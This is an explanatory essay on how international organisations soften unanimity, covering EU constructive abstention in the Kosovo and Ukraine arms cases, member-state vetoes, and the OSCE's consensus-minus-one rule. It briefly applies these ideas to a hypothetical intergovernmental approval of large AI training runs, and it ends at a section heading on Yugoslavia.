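# Constructive abstention and consensus minus one as softened forms of unanimity

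## What unanimity requires and how it can be softened

Constructive abstention and consensus minus one let an international organisation take a decision that one member state does not support, where that state's opposition would normally block it. The European Union (EU) allows constructive abstention in its foreign policy. A state that dislikes a proposal can abstain and make a formal declaration, and the other members can then go ahead. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, used consensus minus one in 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia without its consent. Governments jointly deciding how large an AI system a company may train would face the same choice between strict unanimity and a softened form.

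Under unanimity, a decision passes only if no member entitled to vote votes against it. Under consensus, members adopt a decision without a vote if none of them formally objects. A veto is one member's power to block a decision alone. Softened unanimity is any rule that keeps unanimity or consensus as the norm but lets a decision pass despite a dissenting member.

### Voting no, abstaining, staying away and keeping silent

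Suppose nine states share a river and manage it through a commission. Under their treaty, no state may draw more than a fixed volume of water each year unless the commission allows it. An upstream state asks to draw more. Eight members, including the applicant, are in favour, and the ninth, at the river's mouth, is not. The outcome depends on what the ninth does and on the voting rule in force.

| What the ninth state does | The commission votes by unanimity | The commission works by consensus |
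|---|---|---|
| Votes no, or objects | The request fails | The request fails, unless the commission can turn to a vote |
| Abstains | The request passes in some bodies and fails in those that need nine votes in favour | There is no vote to abstain from; the state can record a reservation, and the request passes |
| Stays away | Depends on the body | The request passes |
| Keeps silent | Silence is not a yes, so it works like an abstention | The request passes |

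In the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states vote, an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision on matters that governments consider sensitive, such as foreign policy, the admission of new members and indirect taxes, according to the Council's *Unanimity*. Eurofound's *Council voting procedure* traces this rule to Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *Challenges in the OSCE* (2017), a report from the Helsinki Commission, the US government body that follows the OSCE, uses a stricter definition in which unanimity implies an affirmative vote. On that reading, eight votes in favour and one abstention would not be enough.

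Sources disagree on whether the EU can decide unanimously while a member is absent. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by unanimity*, no vote may take place while a member state is missing, whereas Euronews (2023) reported that unanimity is possible with one leader away. An older description by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, covers abstention by members "either present or represented", so it is unclear what happens when a member is neither. In December 2023, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed opening EU membership talks with Ukraine. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, persuaded him to leave the room, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks. Because Orbán had agreed to leave and had little reason to contest the result, the episode is better evidence of what leaders will accept than of what the treaties require.

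Consensus requires less of each member. The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (OSCE, 2006) define it as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State", and a representative's absence does not count as an objection. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines it similarly, and *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) breaks that definition into three elements: a meeting, members present, and no formal objection from any of them. A state with doubts can put them on record and still join a consensus. According to a note on working methods by the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2007), the UN's lawyers have advised that such a reservation does not prevent adoption, and that a delegation counts as absent if it announces that it is not taking part.

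Whether consensus gives every state a veto depends on what can happen after an objection. In most UN bodies any member can ask for a vote, so a majority can still adopt the proposal. UNCITRAL had held only one formal vote by 2007, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna, but its members could always have asked for one. Where consensus is the only method, any one participant can "hold the others to ransom", according to UNCITRAL's note. The WTO falls between these cases. Its founding agreement provides for a vote when consensus fails, but its members have almost never held one, so in practice each of the 166 can block a decision.

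Silence can also be a formal procedure. At the OSCE the chair may propose in a meeting that a decision take effect at a set hour unless a state objects. Any state can refuse this procedure at once. If none does, a written objection or amendment before the deadline stops the decision. Otherwise the decision stands, so a state can lose its chance to veto it by overlooking the proposal. In February 2026 a WTO chair tried something similar, proposing to send a draft decision on fisheries subsidies to ministers unless members indicated otherwise by 2 March. No meeting had authorised the method, and he began to reconsider after members reacted. Naidu objects that a meeting gives a state the right to speak, raise points of order and register its position, and that small delegations struggle to follow several informal processes at once.

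### Why states want a veto, and what it costs the others

The most obvious reason for wanting a veto is to block decisions that damage a vital interest. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, adds reasons that apply to the whole membership. A small state has, at least in theory, the same voice as a large one, unlike in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where votes follow quotas. Negotiators have to look for terms that everyone can accept. And states are more likely to comply with what they accepted than with what a majority imposed on them. Security and Human Rights Monitor's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) makes the related point that OSCE states can hold each other to their commitments because every state agreed to all of them. This argument is weaker when a state keeps breaking its commitments, the situation that consensus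 minus one addresses.

The most obvious drawback is deadlock. In April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 WTO members, proposed for the 86th time that the organisation begin to appoint judges to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had every time before. More surprisingly, India objected to an agreement on investment facilitation that 126 members had negotiated over three years. The agreement would have bound only the states that joined it, and Van den Bossche sees no way it would have harmed India. India opposes on principle any negotiations that not all members have approved, and it wants older issues of concern to developing countries settled first.

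That second motive leads to the other drawback, concessions on matters that have little to do with the decision. A state whose agreement is indispensable can demand something in return for it. When Orbán left the room in 2023, the EU released €10 billion that it had frozen in a dispute over the rule of law in Hungary. Sabanadze's *Orban's Ukraine gamble is a blow to the EU's geopolitical ambitions* (2023) presents the money as what he received in return. DW reported that he came back the same night and blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine. A later Hungarian veto held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, and the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, cited this when he called for an end to unanimity in foreign policy, according to Yeni Şafak's *Berlin calls for scrapping EU unanimity on foreign affairs* (2026). That veto only delayed the loan, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Letter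 to Ms. Kaja Kallas* (2026) listed among the EU's achievements by August 2026.

EU governments have continued to argue over vetoes since Orbán lost an election in April 2026. Eleven of them, including France and Germany, wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, that a culture of consensus which prevents action would leave the EU with "legitimacy but no strength", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They asked for more constructive abstention in place of vetoes and for governments to stop linking foreign policy to "substantially unrelated" matters, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to obstructive vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). It is not easy to decide which matters are unrelated. Hungary's new government has made its full support for Ukraine's next steps towards membership depend on a Ukrainian law on minority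 education, according to Vedomosti's *ЕК предложила отказаться от права вето стран ЕС по санкциям и расширению* (2026). The treatment of minorities is a reasonable subject for membership talks, even if Hungary raised it at a convenient time.

The more radical remedy is to replace unanimity with qualified majority voting, which in the EU means 55% of the member states representing 65% of the population. The treaty lets the EU's leaders make that change for parts of foreign policy, though not for defence, but they must agree unanimously, so any state can block it. Softened unanimity is attractive partly because constructive abstention is already in the treaty, and any government can use it without a unanimous decision to change the voting rules.

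### Standing aside and overriding

Constructive abstention and consensus minus one both allow a decision that one state does not support. Constructive abstention is a stand-aside device, a rule under which the dissenting state itself chooses not to block. Under Article 31(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the abstaining state need not apply the decision but accepts that it commits the Union, and nobody can make a state abstain. Consensus minus one is an override device, a rule or practice under which the others decide without the dissenting state's consent. It is open to the other OSCE states when a participating state is in "clear, gross and uncorrected" violation of its commitments.

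In a river commission of nine states that uses constructive abstention, one state can abstain and let an extra withdrawal of water go ahead. It can still block the next request, so the other eight have reason to ask what would persuade it to abstain again. Under consensus minus one, the eight can override that state once some condition is met, so they do not need to offer it anything.

A stand-aside device therefore does not stop a state that is determined to block a decision. India, for example, objected to the investment agreement at the WTO even though the agreement already left it free of any obligation. Being exempt from a decision helps only a state that objects to having to take part.

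Override procedures can deal with a determined objector, but states have to accept them beforehand, each knowing that it may one day be the objector. This may be why the conditions for using them tend to be narrow. The OSCE's consensus minus one requires misconduct. Under its consensus minus two, ministers can send two states in dispute to conciliation without either's consent, but the OSCE says this procedure has never been used. The OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly suggested a numerical condition, "approximate consensus", which would require the agreement of at least 90% of the states, contributing 90% of the budget. States have also tried to override objectors by reinterpreting consensus. After Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text at a conference on an arms trade treaty, some delegations argued that overwhelming support amounted to consensus. The conference president ruled that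 it did not, as *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making* recounts.

Orbán's decision to leave the room counts as a form of standing aside, although no written procedure provided for it, because he could have stayed and voted no. It still counts even though Scholz talked him into leaving and money may have helped. But the episode suggests that a government may want something in return for standing aside.

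### Permission and restriction

A permission decision allows something otherwise forbidden, while a restriction decision forbids or limits something otherwise allowed. The river commission takes a permission decision, because its treaty forbids the extra withdrawal until the members agree to it. If the treaty instead let each state draw as much as it liked until the commission imposed a ceiling, imposing the ceiling would be a restriction decision.

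The difference matters because a veto always preserves the existing rules. With the ban in place, the ninth state's veto keeps water in the river. Without it, the upstream state that wants more water can veto a ceiling and let the water go. Softening unanimity therefore makes extra withdrawals easier to approve under the first treaty and ceilings easier to adopt under the second. EU sanctions are restriction decisions, since trade is lawful until the Council limits it. A government that stands aside on sanctions therefore helps to impose a limit, whereas one that stands aside on a permission helps to lift one.

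An AI scale-up approval would be a permission decision. Developers train an AI system by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large number of arithmetic operations. This number, the training computation, is a rough guide to how capable the system will be, and a regulator can estimate it before training starts. States could therefore agree on a maximum number of operations. A developer that wanted to exceed it would submit evidence that the larger system would be safe, and a body of states would decide whether to allow the training. No international body does this today, though some draft agreements on AI would set one up. Under plain unanimity, a member with a safety objection, meaning a stated reason for thinking the proposed training too dangerous to permit, could block the request, while a softer rule would let the training go ahead despite the objection.

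### Four questions for any such device

A dissenting state's formal right to refuse only partly settles who decides whether it blocks, since enough pressure or a good enough offer can make its freedom to choose mainly formal.

Devices that soften unanimity differ in what they release a dissenter from. A constructive abstainer need not apply the decision. A state that joins an OSCE consensus with a formal reservation gets much less, because OSCE decisions bind all participating states politically. UN lawyers similarly hold that a decision has the same legal status whether it is adopted by consensus or by vote.

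A dissenter may be free of a decision's obligations but still bear its consequences, which matter more for safety. The ninth state in the river commission may owe nothing towards the new pumping station upstream and still find less water at its own docks. The Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary Skips Vote on Ukraine's EU Accession* reported that Orbán's political director said at the 2023 summit that Hungary had not blocked the decision but took no responsibility for it. A state can disclaim responsibility for a membership negotiation, in which Hungary would have further votes, but doing so would be little use against an accident that crossed borders.

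A state that stays away from a decision need not give its reasons. When a state does object formally, the OSCE attaches its reservation to the text of the decision and publishes the two together. UN bodies by custom record dissents in their reports, generally in the dissenter's own words. Neither practice obliges the majority to reply. In 2024 China proposed to other WTO members that a state blocking consensus should give clear and convincing reasons and keep negotiating, and that a special consultation should follow where an overwhelming majority was in favour. Under that proposal the objection would have to be discussed, but only the blocking state would have to explain itself, and the states in favour would not have to say why they think it safe to go ahead.

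## EU constructive abstention: Kosovo in 2008 and arms for Ukraine since 2022

EU governments have used the founding treaty's provision for constructive abstention only a handful of times since it came into force in 1999. When used, it has worked much as its drafters intended. A police and justice mission went to Kosovo although Cyprus did not want to take part, and the EU paid for weapons for Ukraine although Austria, Ireland and Malta did not want to fund them. In both cases the dissenting governments wanted to stay out but were willing to let the others go ahead. Constructive abstention has been of little use in the EU's better-known recent disputes, which mostly involved governments that wanted to stop a decision or get something in return for agreeing to it.

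### How the rule works

The rule covers decisions under the treaty's chapter on foreign and security policy, such as sanctions and civilian or military missions abroad. With a few exceptions, the Council has to take these decisions unanimously. A minister who dislikes a proposal can vote against it, which blocks it, or abstain in one of two ways.

An ordinary abstention does not stop a decision from passing, and the decision binds the abstaining state just as it binds the states that voted for it. *Simple Abstention and Constructive Abstention in the Context of International Economic Sanctions* (Bartoloni 2023) describes the effect of such an abstention as purely political. Belgium abstained in this way in October 2022, when the EU adopted its eighth package of sanctions against Russia, because it feared for its steel industry. It still had to apply the sanctions. Prime Minister Alexander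 De Croo said that Belgium had not wanted to break European solidarity and that vetoing sanctions against Russia would have been a first for his country.

An abstention becomes constructive when the minister adds a formal declaration. Article 31(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* then releases the state from the decision, which still commits the Union. The state must refrain from any action "likely to conflict with or impede Union action" based on the decision, and the other members must respect its position. The state need not give reasons for abstaining, whereas in the few areas of foreign policy where the Council can decide by qualified majority, a state can prevent the vote only by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy".

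Constructive abstention excuses a state only from helping to carry out the decision. Once the EU has sent a mission to a country, outside governments can treat it as the mission of all 27 members, and a state that abstained cannot pursue a rival policy there. Wessel and Böttner, in a treaty commentary that Bartoloni quotes, conclude that a formal declaration does not free the abstaining state from the decision's binding effect.

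An abstaining state is sometimes also exempt from paying, under Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The EU's common budget normally funds civilian missions, so a state that abstains on one still contributes through its ordinary budget payments. The budget cannot fund operations with military or defence implications. Member states normally share those costs in proportion to national income, but a state that has abstained with a formal declaration does not have to contribute.

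| What the minister does | Does the decision pass? | Must the state apply it? | Must the state help to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes no | No | There is nothing to apply | There is nothing to pay for |
| Abstains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstains with a formal declaration | Yes, below the blocking threshold | No, but it must not obstruct it | For civilian missions, through the EU budget; for military operations, no |

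A decision fails if the states abstaining with a declaration make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members and about 450 million people, that is at least nine states with about 150 million inhabitants between them. The nine smallest members have about 20 million, so all of them could abstain constructively without blocking a decision. Germany, France and seven of the smallest states would be enough to block one. Ordinary abstentions do not count towards the threshold, presumably because the states that make them still have to apply the decision.

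The threshold keeps the Union from committing itself to a policy that much of its membership will not carry out, even when no state wants to cast a veto. It gives those nine states no extra power to block, since any one of them could have stopped the decision by voting no.

### Why the Amsterdam Treaty introduced it

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the common foreign policy and made unanimity the general rule for it. Bartoloni thinks governments would not otherwise have accepted a common foreign policy. In a declaration attached to the treaty, they promised to avoid, as far as possible, blocking decisions that a qualified majority supported. But a government that disliked a policy still had to either join it or block it for everyone.

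The Amsterdam Treaty, signed in 1997, gave dissenters a way out of that choice. Törö, cited by Bartoloni, describes the benefit as letting a state reject its own participation in an operation instead of the whole operation. The timing also helps to explain the treaty's exemption from military costs. Austria, Finland and Sweden had joined the EU in 1995, so with Ireland it had four members outside any military alliance. Amsterdam also brought peacekeeping and crisis management within the EU's foreign policy. A state whose laws or voters would not let it take part in a military operation needed a way to let the others run one.

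The original blocking threshold was more than a third of the Council's weighted votes. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, replaced it with the present test based on the number of states and their population.

### Cyprus and the mission to Kosovo

In early 2008 Kosovo, a province of Serbia under United Nations administration, was about to declare independence against Serbia's wishes. The EU planned a civilian mission, EULEX Kosovo, to support Kosovo's police, courts and customs service. When the Council established the mission on 4 February 2008, Cyprus abstained with a formal declaration, nearly nine years after constructive abstention had become available.

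Kosovo declared independence thirteen days later, so Cyprus was not voting on whether to recognise it. Cyprus probably abstained because of its own history. Turkish troops have held the north of the island since 1974, and the administration there proclaimed a state in 1983 that only Turkey recognises. The Cypriot government therefore had good reason not to help build up the institutions of a territory that was about to secede without its parent state's consent. Its reason for not vetoing the mission is less clear, but a veto would have set Cyprus against nearly all its partners over a region where it had few direct interests.

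Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain also declined to recognise Kosovo. None of them can have voted against the mission, because one vote against would have stopped it. Bartoloni attributes a formal declaration only to Cyprus, so the decision applied in full to the other four, whether they voted in favour or abstained without a declaration. EULEX took no position on whether Kosovo was a state, which must have made the mission easier for them to accept.

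*Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (Fiott and Tercovich, 2023), a study commissioned by the European Parliament's research service, compares unanimity with majority voting in four cases on speed, effectiveness, unity and resistance to foreign influence. It draws on documents, a workshop and 20 interviews. Fiott and Tercovich find that the abstention let the EU deploy the Kosovo mission as fast as a majority vote would have, but also exposed divisions among the members and further strained the mission's resources. They think majority voting would have raised the same doubts about unity and effectiveness. These comparisons with a majority vote can't be tested, but they suggest that the disagreement over Kosovo contributed more to these problems than the way ministers voted.

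Cyprus gained little in material terms. It could decline to send police officers or judges, but governments choose whether to second staff to such missions anyway. The EU budget funded EULEX, so Cyprus still paid its share. It also had to accept that the Union was running a mission in Kosovo. The main benefit was a formal record that Cyprus had not supported the mission, which may have been what its government wanted, since it was worried about setting a precedent.

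### Arms for Ukraine

The abstentions on Ukraine had more practical significance because they concerned military spending. In 2021 the EU created the European Peace Facility, a fund outside its ordinary budget that pays for military operations and supplies equipment to other countries' armed forces. Member states pay into it according to their national income. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Council adopted two separate decisions to help Ukraine through the fund. One provided €450 million for equipment designed to deliver lethal force, and the other provided €50 million for supplies such as fuel and protective equipment.

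Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained constructively on the lethal equipment and supported the rest. Austria and Malta have neutrality written into their constitutions. Ireland's neutrality is mainly a matter of policy, though its constitution bars it from joining an EU common defence. Kiorri's *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks* describes the three governments as unwilling to help fund weapons deliveries but unwilling to stop others from doing so.

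The abstaining states did not save any money. Under the Peace Facility's rules, which carry over the principle of Article 41(2), a state that abstains with a formal declaration on lethal equipment does not contribute to its cost. But it must pay correspondingly more towards other assistance, so that its total contribution stays in proportion to its national income. Ireland used this arrangement when the lethal aid decision was later amended, stating its "preference to contribute instead" to the parallel decision on non-lethal support (Council of the EU, 2023).

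The three countries account for roughly a twentieth of the EU's national income, so their share of the first €500 million was about €25 million, well within the €50 million for non-lethal supplies. The arrangement depends on there being enough spending that abstaining states are willing to fund. With many more abstainers, or a much smaller non-lethal programme, some abstainers would have paid less and the other states would have had to make up the difference. The total for Ukraine grew to about €3.6 billion by February 2023.

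Spending Ireland's money on fuel instead of weapons did not reduce the supply of weapons, because other states could then pay for less of the fuel and spend the difference on ammunition. The abstention changed only what Irish money bought. That can satisfy a government that objects to taking part in arming a country at war, but not one that thinks the deliveries might widen the war, since a wider war could reach Vienna or Dublin regardless of who paid for the weapons.

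Hungary also abstained constructively in October 2022, when the Council set up a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. Its foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said that Hungary was the only country not to vote for the proposal. The Council record from 2023 also contains a Hungarian declaration of constructive abstention on the amendment to the lethal aid decision.

Kiorri, writing for Euronews, counts only two uses of constructive abstention, by Cyprus in 2008 and by Austria, Ireland and Malta in 2022. The two Hungarian cases bring the total to at least four occasions and five states. The total depends partly on whether one counts repeat declarations, since governments vote again each time they amend an aid programme, and a state that wants to stay out has to declare its position again. Even on a generous count, governments have rarely used constructive abstention.

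Fiott and Tercovich see the response to the war in Ukraine as evidence that states are increasingly likely to abstain, with or without a declaration, to avoid using a veto. Most of their evidence comes from 2022, when Russia's invasion had made governments unusually anxious to appear united.

### Whether the release reaches sanctions

EU sanctions require two legal acts. The Council first adopts a foreign policy decision unanimously. It then adopts a regulation, binding on companies and customs officers, by qualified majority under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A constructive abstention releases a state from the foreign policy decision, but whether it also releases the state from the regulation is disputed.

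On a strict reading, the foreign policy decision and the regulation are separate acts. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *Bank Melli* judgment that each is autonomous and has its own procedure, and Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union separates foreign policy from the EU's other powers. The regulation would therefore bind a state that had abstained constructively from the decision, even if that state had also voted against the regulation. It would have to enforce a ban on Russian steel under the regulation, although the foreign policy decision did not oblige it to do so.

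Bartoloni finds this hard to accept and argues that the abstention should cover both acts. She relies on *Bank Refah*, a 2020 judgment in which the court held that people harmed by sanctions could claim damages whichever of the two acts contained the sanctions. The court reasoned that judicial protection had to be coherent, and Bartoloni infers that coherence also requires the voting rules of foreign policy to carry over to the regulation. This extends the judgment considerably, because it concerned remedies for people and companies, not which governments have to apply sanctions.

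Even if Bartoloni is right, the abstaining state would gain little. Goods move freely inside the EU, so if one country could still import Russian steel, traders could sell it on to the other 26. That would undermine the sanctions, which the abstaining state has undertaken not to impede. It could try to keep the steel from leaving its territory. The other members could also restrict their trade with it, which Bartoloni thinks EU law might allow on grounds of public policy. She expects the duty of loyalty to become so burdensome that the abstaining state would in practice have to apply the sanctions. She therefore sees almost no difference between constructive and ordinary abstention on sanctions. The EU's opt-out on genetically modified crops mostly avoids this problem, since it lets states ban cultivation but not trade.

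Her argument would explain why governments that dislike a sanctions package have dealt with it in other ways. Belgium registered its disagreement with an ordinary abstention. Hungary, which depended on Russian oil, negotiated a temporary exception for pipeline imports before it accepted the sixth package in 2022. Because such an exception is part of the sanctions themselves, it makes clear what the state may import, and the other governments can agree its limits in advance.

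When Austria declines to pay for weapons through the Peace Facility, other states can supply the money, but they cannot close another state's border to a product if that state declines to do so.

### Governments that blocked instead

Vetoes have been much more common than constructive abstentions. Ovádek's *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* lists publicly reported cases in which a member state blocked joint action, permanently or temporarily, under a procedure requiring unanimity. At the start of 2026 it included 44 vetoes by 15 states since June 2011, and Hungary had cast the most. Press reports in March 2026 gave a total of 48, including 21 by Hungary.

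These numbers are only a rough guide. Ovádek counts every reported veto, including repeat vetoes on the same issue, and gives a veto on the wording of a statement the same weight as one on corporate tax. The list also misses vetoes that nobody reported and proposals that never reached the agenda because governments knew someone would block them. For example, Greece held up membership talks with what is now North Macedonia for over a decade. A government that opposes a measure can also keep quiet if it expects another to veto it, so the list may make Hungary look more isolated than it was.

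Constructive abstention also could not have replaced all of these vetoes, because it is available only in foreign and security policy, not in taxation or the admission of new members.

That restriction applies to the episode that most resembles constructive abstention, when Orbán left the room in December 2023 and the other leaders opened membership talks with Ukraine without him. He made no formal declaration, and Article 31(1) gave him no basis for one, because accession falls under a different part of the treaty. The article also provides for declarations by members of the Council, which is made up of ministers, and Orbán was at a meeting of the European Council, which is made up of heads of state or government. The decision therefore committed Hungary as much as the 26 states whose leaders had stayed. Hungary had not accepted the specific duty not to impede that comes with constructive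 abstention, and it kept its veto over the later steps in the negotiations. Hungary's next government, under Péter Magyar, has also used that veto, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026).

The dispute over the €90 billion loan to Ukraine is a harder case for any device that lets states stand aside. EU leaders agreed the loan in December 2025 and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from taking part. Hungary accepted that arrangement, then moved to veto the loan. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, told Kiorri she believed no government had previously vetoed something it had agreed not to veto. Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție* attributes the veto to an unrelated quarrel with Ukraine over the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil. The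 exemption already freed Hungary from the decision's obligations, as constructive abstention would have, but Hungary blocked the loan anyway because it objected to something else.

Constructive abstention would have been a poor substitute here, since a government that uses its vote as leverage loses that leverage by abstaining. The EU has instead looked for ways to act without the objector. The leaders have issued some conclusions on Ukraine in the name of 26 members. For the €90 billion loan, the EU used enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets a group of at least nine states proceed among themselves. Ministers have also invoked Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency provision that allows a qualified majority to decide. Kiorri reports that lawyers disagree sharply over the use of Article 122, because it does not define how serious an emergency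 has to be. Each workaround also has a political drawback. Nguyen thinks the separate conclusions, for example, make the EU look unable to act as one.

### The letter of September 2026 and what followed

In September 2026, eleven governments wrote to Kallas to ask for more constructive abstention. Germany led the initiative, with Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. Orbán had been out of office for several months, but vetoes had continued. A week before the letter, according to Euractiv, Slovenia prevented the EU from issuing a joint statement against Israeli settlement plans in the West Bank.

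In their letter, the governments set out five principles and stressed that the treaties already provided a legal basis for all of them. They called for sincere cooperation, greater use of constructive abstention, an end to linking unrelated issues, a search for ways to use majority voting, and fuller explanations from states that resist a majority vote. The treaty requires such states to give "vital and stated reasons", and the governments wanted these to be detailed enough for real consultation. Pala (2026) adds that they asked governments not to let an objection to one part of a proposal prevent a decision on the whole. They also wanted states to raise concerns early enough for others to look for a compromise.

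States would keep their right to vote no, but the aim is to make governments less willing to use it. Petar Tanev, an analyst of European politics, told The Insider that a state would still be able to say "we are not taking part" but would find it harder to forbid the others to act. He expected blocking to become more politically damaging first, and the procedure to change only later. Kallas supported the idea after a meeting of foreign ministers in Ireland on 2 September. According to *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), she wanted states that disagreed to abstain constructively and "let others move".

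Of the five states known to have used constructive abstention, only Austria signed the letter; Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland and Malta did not. The letter also called for majority voting, which a state may oppose while still being willing to abstain when it suits. Still, most of the pressure to abstain comes from governments that have not needed to do so.

Small states have a particular reason to be wary, because their votes count for little when population matters and they see the veto as a last defence against larger members. None of the three Baltic states signed. In Estonia, the Reform Party declined to back a resolution against unanimity at a congress of European liberal parties. Yoko Alender, one of its MPs, argued that a small country needed unanimity in foreign and security policy for its own security, according to ERR News' *Reform Party withholds support for ending EU foreign policy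 veto*. Yet she said the party had proposed stopping individual states from blocking decisions on sanctions and human rights. Hungary's vetoes on Ukraine have hurt Estonia, but Estonia can also imagine needing a veto itself.

Slovakia's objection is broader. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, has said that abolishing the veto would be a retreat from democratic principles and could lead to the break-up of the European project, according to TASR's *Jedenásť krajín EÚ chce zrušiť veto v zahraničnej politike*. Fico has used the veto several times to pursue Slovak interests, so he has a stake in keeping it, though that does not refute his argument that small states would lose influence over decisions that bind them. Luxembourg, one of the smallest members, signed the letter, so size alone does not decide a government's position.

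The European liberals, meeting in Vienna, proposed a compromise they called a collective veto. At least five states, representing 15% of the members and 5% of the population, would have to object together to block a decision. Small states could still do this. Ireland, Denmark, Finland, Slovakia and Croatia, for example, would qualify with about 26 million people out of 450 million. A single government could no longer stop the rest, however strong its reasons. If few others shared its concern, it could only abstain or accept whatever exemption the majority was willing to give it.

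The ministers could not adopt anything in Ireland because the meeting was informal, according to Eunews' *Unity versus unanimity* (2026). Kallas said afterwards that the new secretary-general of the EU's diplomatic service had already begun touring the capitals to promote the discussion, the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported. The more concrete proposals would replace unanimity altogether. Krone's *Berlin will Vetos gegen Ukraine-Hilfe verhindern* reports that Germany wants the EU's 2028–2034 budget to allow a qualified majority to approve additional aid for Ukraine, within limits. Four member states currently refuse to fund such aid through the EU budget and could otherwise threaten a veto.

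In October 2026 the European Commission proposed majority voting for most decisions on the way to EU membership, including the opening of each group of negotiating topics. Constructive abstention does not apply to these decisions. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has also argued for stricter safeguards after new members join. According to Antena 3's *Ursula von der Leyen își dorește o Uniune mai mare*, these would let the EU suspend a new member's voting rights for breaching its values in the most serious cases.

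The EU already has a procedure of that kind for existing members. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the other states can suspend a government's voting rights after they unanimously find, without counting its vote, that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. Like consensus minus one, it lets the others override a state because of that state's misconduct. The EU began the procedure against Hungary in 2018 but never reached a suspension. Nguyen argues that this is partly because the Council is reluctant to take so drastic a step, and partly because more than one government has had reason to fear being next.

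## The OSCE's consensus minus one and the suspension of Yugoslavia in 1992

In July 1992 the members of the OSCE barred Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, from their meetings against its will, and it stayed out for eight years. The EU began a similar suspension against Hungary but never finished it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked the OSCE's members to suspend Russia too, but they did not. This is partly because consensus minus one lets the others disregard only one state's objection, so a single ally can protect an accused state. No ally blocked Yugoslavia's suspension in 1992, but most observers expected Belarus to block Russia's.

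### The rule adopted in Prague

Until 1995 the OSCE was the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of meetings between the two Cold War blocs and the neutral states. It worked by consensus from 1973. *The Consensus Rule* (Schlager 2020), a brief for the Helsinki Commission, quotes the original definition, under which an objection counted only if a representative submitted it as an obstacle to the decision. A delegate could therefore criticise a text without blocking it. The shorter 2006 definition has much the same effect, since it covers only objections to a decision's adoption.

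Larger states soon looked for ways around the consensus rule. In 1973 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, threatened to abandon consensus because Malta was holding out for a special status for some southern Mediterranean states. Ten years later Malta blocked the final document of a conference in Madrid. The other 34 states considered endorsing the text in separate declarations, which would have left the rule formally intact, but Malta gave way first. Andrei Zagorski, a scholar at the Russian Academy of Sciences, recounts both episodes in the article on consensus that Security and Human Rights Monitor republished.

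In January 1992, while Yugoslavia was breaking apart, ministers wrote an exception to the consensus rule into paragraph 16 of the Prague Document (CSCE, 1992). In cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations of relevant CSCE commitments", the Council of foreign ministers, or the Committee of Senior Officials, which acted for the ministers between their meetings, could take "appropriate action", if necessary without the consent of "the State concerned". They could only make declarations or take "other political steps", which had to take effect outside that state's territory.

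This wording lets the other states act without the offender's consent, but they must all still agree that the violations have occurred and on what to do about them. The territorial limit means that they can condemn the offender or shut it out of meetings abroad but cannot send monitors or troops across its border. The paragraph does not mention suspension, set a time limit or provide for an independent finding of fact. Ministers asked a later meeting in Helsinki to work out how to apply the rule, but Zagorski reports that states never took this further. The ministers adopted the document by consensus, so neither Yugoslavia nor Russia can have objected to the rule, which other states later wanted to use against them.

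### The Mosul opinion of 1925

The idea that a state should not have a veto in its own case is much older than the CSCE. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied it in November 1925 to a dispute over Mosul. Turkey claimed the province, and so did Britain on behalf of Iraq, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate. Under the Treaty of Lausanne, the dispute would go to the League's Council if the two could not settle it themselves. Turkey maintained that the Council could not fix a frontier without Turkish consent, and the Council asked the court whether its decision had to be unanimous and whether the two parties could vote.

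The court held that the Council's decision had to be unanimous, as usual. It also held that Britain and Turkey could vote, but that their votes would not count toward unanimity. Otherwise either of them could have blocked the settlement that the Council was to make under the treaty. The court noted that the League's covenant already excluded the parties' votes in some disputes, and the vote of a member facing expulsion. It also relied on the maxim that no one can be judge in his own suit. The Council awarded most of the province to Iraq that December, and Turkey accepted the frontier in a treaty the following year.

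The Prague Document uses the same technique as the court, keeping unanimity but leaving out the interested state, though it does not cite the court. The court set aside Britain's and Turkey's votes because they were parties to the dispute, without blaming either, whereas the Prague rule applies only to a state that has seriously broken its commitments. Any state wronged by the breach keeps its vote. Neither approach removes the vote of an excluded state's ally, which may care a great deal about the outcome but is not formally judging its own case.

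### Two decisions against Yugoslavia

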